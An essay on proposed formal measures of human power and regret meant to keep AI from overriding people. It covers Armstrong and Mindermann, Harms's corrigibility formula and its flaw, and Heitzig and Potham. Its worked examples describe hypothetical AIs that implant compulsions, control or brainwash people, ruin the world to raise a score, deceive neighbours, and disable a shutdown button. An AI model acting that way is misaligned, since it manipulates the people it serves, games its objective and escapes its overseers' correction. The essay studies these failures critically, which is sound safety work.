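If users give higher ratings to conversations that could disempower them, an AI trained to earn good ratings may learn to have more of those conversations. Training it to do well on the regret and reward-sensitivity tests seems better. But a test that detects overriding in an AI built for another purpose may stop detecting it once the AI is trained to score well on that test, because the AI may find ways to do so that its designers didn't think of.

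### Betting on an unlikely reward

The AI that gave a woman a compulsion to hum at dinner was using a calculation from Appendix B.2 of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The AI is almost sure that her reward is R, but it gives a small probability ε to the twisted reward, under which she wants whatever the AI has made her pursue. If it leaves her alone, she pursues R perfectly. Both rewards agree about the value of that:

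V∗(R)

If the AI makes her pursue another reward Rᵃ, she follows the policy πᵃ, and the expected value is

ε V∗(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V(R|πᵃ)

The first term covers the possibility that she now wants Rᵃ, which she gets in full. The second covers the much more likely possibility that she still wants R and gets only as much of it as πᵃ happens to provide.

Suppose the model covers 100 evenings, with a reward of at most 1 for each. The woman only wants to hear a band that plays nearby on five of those evenings, so V∗(R) is 5. The AI can make her hum every evening, which is worth 100 under the twisted reward. She still goes to the concerts, but her humming spoils them slightly, so she gets 4.5 under her real reward. If ε is 1%, the AI's expected reward is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455 if it intervenes and 5 if it leaves her alone, so it intervenes. The break-even value of ε is 0.5/95.5, or about 0.005.

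With a better choice of Rᵃ, the probability can be even smaller. Suppose the AI makes her want to hum on the 95 free evenings and enjoy the five concerts in silence. She then gets the full 5 by her real reward and 100 by the twisted one, so intervening is worthwhile for any ε above zero. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that God exists justifies belief because the promised reward is so great. But the AI doesn't need an enormous reward, only a compulsion that is easy to satisfy and barely reduces her real reward, so limiting the size of rewards doesn't solve the problem.

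An AI that minimised its expected action regret would make the same choice. For each possible reward, the best result it could have achieved is the same whatever it does, so lowering expected regret is the same as raising expected value. Minimising situation regret gives a different result. The table uses the first version of the compulsion, with ε at 1%.

| What the AI does | Expected value | Expected action regret | Expected situation regret |
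|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Makes her hum | 5.455 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Under the twisted reward, leaving her alone has an action regret of 95, because she could have hummed happily for 100 evenings. It has no situation regret, because she did as well as she could without the compulsion. An AI that minimised situation regret would therefore leave her alone to go to her concerts.

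### Lowering an imperfect person's regret

Situation regret protects this woman only because she chooses perfectly when the AI leaves her alone. The cook who misread her recipe, by contrast, got a dinner worth 0.3 when she could have had one worth 0.5. An AI could lower the cook's situation regret by controlling her, or by throwing away her ingredients so that she could only have bread worth 0.1.

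| What the AI does | Her dinner | Situation regret | Action regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her to cook | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Controls her behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Throws away the ingredients | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Throwing away the ingredients minimises situation regret because she can't misuse options she doesn't have. An AI that minimised situation regret would rate this as highly as controlling her, even though it leaves her with the worst dinner in the table. Action regret rules out throwing away the ingredients, but controlling her gets a perfect score on both measures.

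Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that if a person's policy falls short of the best one for a reward R, the AI gains the whole shortfall by turning that person into a perfect R-maximiser. The AI that makes the woman hum has to give weight to an improbable reward, but this AI can be certain that R is right. So even if designers excluded every twisted reward, the AI would still have a reason to take control of anyone who makes mistakes.

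### Harms's measure of power

Adding the sensitivity test would count against the takeover. But that test measures what a person does, so an AI could pass it without giving her any real control. For example, the AI could give her a panel with a button for each dinner and bring her bread whichever button she pressed. Her choice of button would still depend perfectly on what she wanted, so the AI would pass.

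In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that also takes account of what she gets. It was part of a plan to build an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, since he thought any other goal might give the AI reasons to resist correction. Harms defines a person's *power* as how much better things turn out, by her values, when her action comes from those values and not from values drawn at random. Power is the average of

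v(outcome when the action comes from v) − v(outcome when the action comes from v′)

where v and v′ are two random draws from a fixed list of possible values. In both halves, v judges the outcome.

His example is a queen who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so the expected rating of her meal is 44.5. If her orders came from random tastes, all three dishes would be equally likely and the expected rating would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always obeyed would raise it to about 57. But if they read her body language and brought her favourite whatever she ordered, her power would be 0, even though she would eat pizza every night, because her orders would make no difference.

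This measure catches some cases that one of Armstrong's tests misses. Suppose enjoyment and pleasure are equally likely, and the dinner a woman wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If she is competent, her power is 0.5. If an agent drugs her into eating the feast, her power is 0, even though her regret is 0. If the agent instead swaps the labels on the feast and the heroin, her power is −0.5, even though her sensitivity is perfect.

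A reader asked why an AI that found pizza easy to provide wouldn't just make everyone order pizza. Harms answered that people's power would then be zero, because their orders would no longer depend on their values.

The list of possible values needs fixed weights, and Harms suggested giving simpler values more weight. If the weights were instead the actual probabilities that people hold each set of values, an AI could often raise its score by making people's values more random.

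### A reward for ruin

In 2025 Harms reported a serious flaw in this formula. The AI may be able to observe a person's values directly, for instance from her body language. The formula gives her the random values v′ in both halves of the comparison, to stop the AI from earning a good score by ignoring her actions, as the mind-reading servants did. In the first half, her action comes from v, as if by mistake, so it may not fit the values the AI observes, whereas in the second half it comes from v′ and always fits them.

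The formula subtracts the second half, so an AI can raise its score by making that half worse. Suppose the person has one of two equally likely sets of values. A world that is ideal for one set is worth 1 by that set and 0 by the other, and a ruined world is worth −10 by both. An obedient AI does what the person requests through her action. A ruinous AI does the same when her action doesn't fit her values, but ruins the world when her action fits them.

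| | If v and v′ are the same | If v and v′ differ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruinous AI | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

The ruin cancels out when the two draws are the same, because it appears in both halves, but when they differ it appears only in the half that the formula subtracts. A worse ruin would therefore give the ruinous AI an even higher score, such as 500.5 if the ruin were worth −1,000.

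In real life, people's actions usually fit their values, so this AI would usually ruin the world. Harms concluded that his formula gave an AI reason to become incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as it could into something that people with typical values would hate. He had already expressed some concern about the subtracted term in 2024, and had warned that the formula was bound to be wrong somewhere. He said that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to notice the problem, though few had checked the mathematics.

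One possible repair is to drop the subtraction. The obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But Harms worried about what the AI would do if a person's request was unclear. It might act on the simplest or most typical values, and if most of these favoured an AI that accumulates power, it might accumulate power until the person clarified the request.

Harms also considered keeping the subtraction but using a third random draw for the values the AI observes in the second half, so that the action in that half no longer has to fit those values. In the example, the obedient AI still scores 0.5 and the ruinous AI's score falls to 0.25. But this version still rewards outcomes that people with other values would hate. An AI that can always find an outcome worth 0.9 by the values behind the action and −10 by the other set scores 5.45, far more than the obedient AI. Harms objected that this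 version was even more complex and kept the minus sign. He decided to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal.

Harms also became more pessimistic about finding such faults by trial and error. If an engine makes a grinding noise, a mechanic can tinker until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Developers who keep correcting an AI until it shows no sign of manipulating people may likewise have removed only the signs. The mechanic can test the repair by driving the car, but releasing a powerful AI to test it could be disastrous.

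### Penalising changes in people's values

The power formula doesn't protect the values a person actually has. An AI that could increase her power by brainwashing her would do so. In 2024 Harms therefore measured how much more power she has than if the AI had been inactive, and multiplied that gain by a score for how similar her likely values are to those she would have had in that case. The score is 1 if the two sets of values are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

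This penalty can discourage teaching. Suppose an AI can increase a student's power by 10 without changing her values. If it also discusses the history of philosophy with her, her power increases by 12, but the similarity falls to 0.8. The discussion reduces the AI's total from 10 to 9.6, so the AI avoids it. Harms pointed out this problem himself and added that the AI might even brainwash people to undo whatever they had learned from it.

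A commenter objected that the penalty also stops an AI from protecting people against others. Suppose a website would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the AI did nothing. Blocking the website would make his values differ from that baseline, so the AI would lose points for protecting him. Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse, because the AI also couldn't give people general tools for protecting themselves, and in the extreme case it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so. In Bob's case, if the website happened to be down, the AI would have a reason to show him the conspiracy theories itself.

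Harms suggested fixing this by comparing the person's values with what they would be if the AI froze for one minute. An AI could then build someone a fortress against propagandists when she asked for one, because a one-minute pause would hardly affect her values. But a minute of manipulation may hardly affect them either, so an AI could change her values a great deal over a year while keeping each minute's penalty small.

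Another commenter proposed giving the AI a budget for how much it may influence a person when following each instruction. If a woman asked it to teach her philosophy, it could change her mind about as much as philosophy teaching ordinarily does. Harms liked the idea but worried that the AI might misuse its budget, for example by brainwashing her for a propagandist who gave it resources in return. The budget would have to limit the AI's methods as well as the amount of influence.

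### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power without subtracting anything. They consider many goals that a person might have, and for each goal g they estimate V(g), the probability that she would reach it if it were her goal. Her power in bits is

log₂ of the sum over all goals of V(g)^ζ

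The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. They favour setting it to 2. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power.

The next table applies this formula to the dinner examples. For the swapped labels, we assume the woman has a 1% chance of opening the wrong box by accident, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

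| What happens | V(feast) | V(heroin) | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses competently | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| She chooses noisily | 60% | 60% | −0.47 |
| An agent forces her to take the heroin | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| An agent forces her to take the feast | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| An agent swaps the labels | 1% | 1% | −12.3 |

Every form of interference lowers the competent woman's score, but forcing either dinner on the noisy woman raises hers from −0.47 to 0. With two options and ζ = 2, an AI maximising her power for this one dinner would have a reason to control her if she got what she wanted less than about 71% of the time. Teaching her to choose reliably would raise her score even more. Heitzig and Potham's AI also counts her later power, so it might leave her alone if it expected her to improve. If she couldn't improve, this version of the measure would favour controlling her, as regret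 does.

The AI doesn't try to work out which goal she has, so it avoids the problem of inferring her reward from her behaviour. It still needs a planner to predict how she would pursue goals she doesn't have. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes act from habit or social norms and are otherwise noisily rational, with a reliability β that can depend on the situation. They also assume that each person has fixed beliefs about how others will behave, and expects the AI to do the worst thing its promises don't rule out. They make this last assumption to give the AI a reason to make clear promises, and don't claim that it is realistic.

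These assumptions lead to some sensible behaviour. The AI won't overwhelm people with options, because they make more mistakes when choosing from a longer list. The best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

If β and ζ are both 2, this is about six, and a person would pick the one she wanted about 60% of the time.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from axioms, one of which is that power should increase when any goal becomes easier to reach. They also analyse when an AI should ask for confirmation of an order. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. Her ability to get what she wants is 0.89 if the AI obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice gives slightly less than 0.96 because of the added delay,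 so the AI asks once.

The 2025 paper tested the approach in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know about this goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This result shows that an AI can be useful without knowing what someone wants. The experiment provides little evidence about overriding, because the human's only obstacle was a door and the robot had no opportunity to drug or deceive anyone. The 2026 paper contains no experiments with people or simulations and leaves such tests to later work.

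Both papers acknowledge that the AI might sometimes deceive people. Suppose ten neighbours would each help repair a bridge only if they expected the others to help. The AI could falsely tell each neighbour that the other nine had already agreed, and the repaired bridge would let all ten reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they only occur when they increase people's total power. That isn't very reassuring, because it assumes that total power is the right measure, which is what the example calls into question. They do suggest penalising the AI for differences between its own predictions of people's behaviour and what people expect of each other.

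The AI would also tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. In the 2025 analysis, it leaves the button working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. It usually allows people to pause it, but may refuse if it considers its help valuable enough. If someone wanted to be rid of the AI for good and it disabled the button, it would be overriding her preference in order to increase her power.

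Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so their AI doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. It favours higher-scoring actions, and the designer sets how strongly. At the setting they used in the grid, if one of two actions has half the expected long-term loss of the other, the AI chooses it 97% of the time. This gives some protection when the wrong action scores slightly higher than the right one, but very little when it scores much higher.

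The AI's model of people may also be wrong in a way that makes its own performance look better. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. For example, an AI that overestimated how well people cope with complicated choices would credit itself with giving them power they couldn't use. They call for independent researchers to search the whole system for such failures, including its model of human behaviour.
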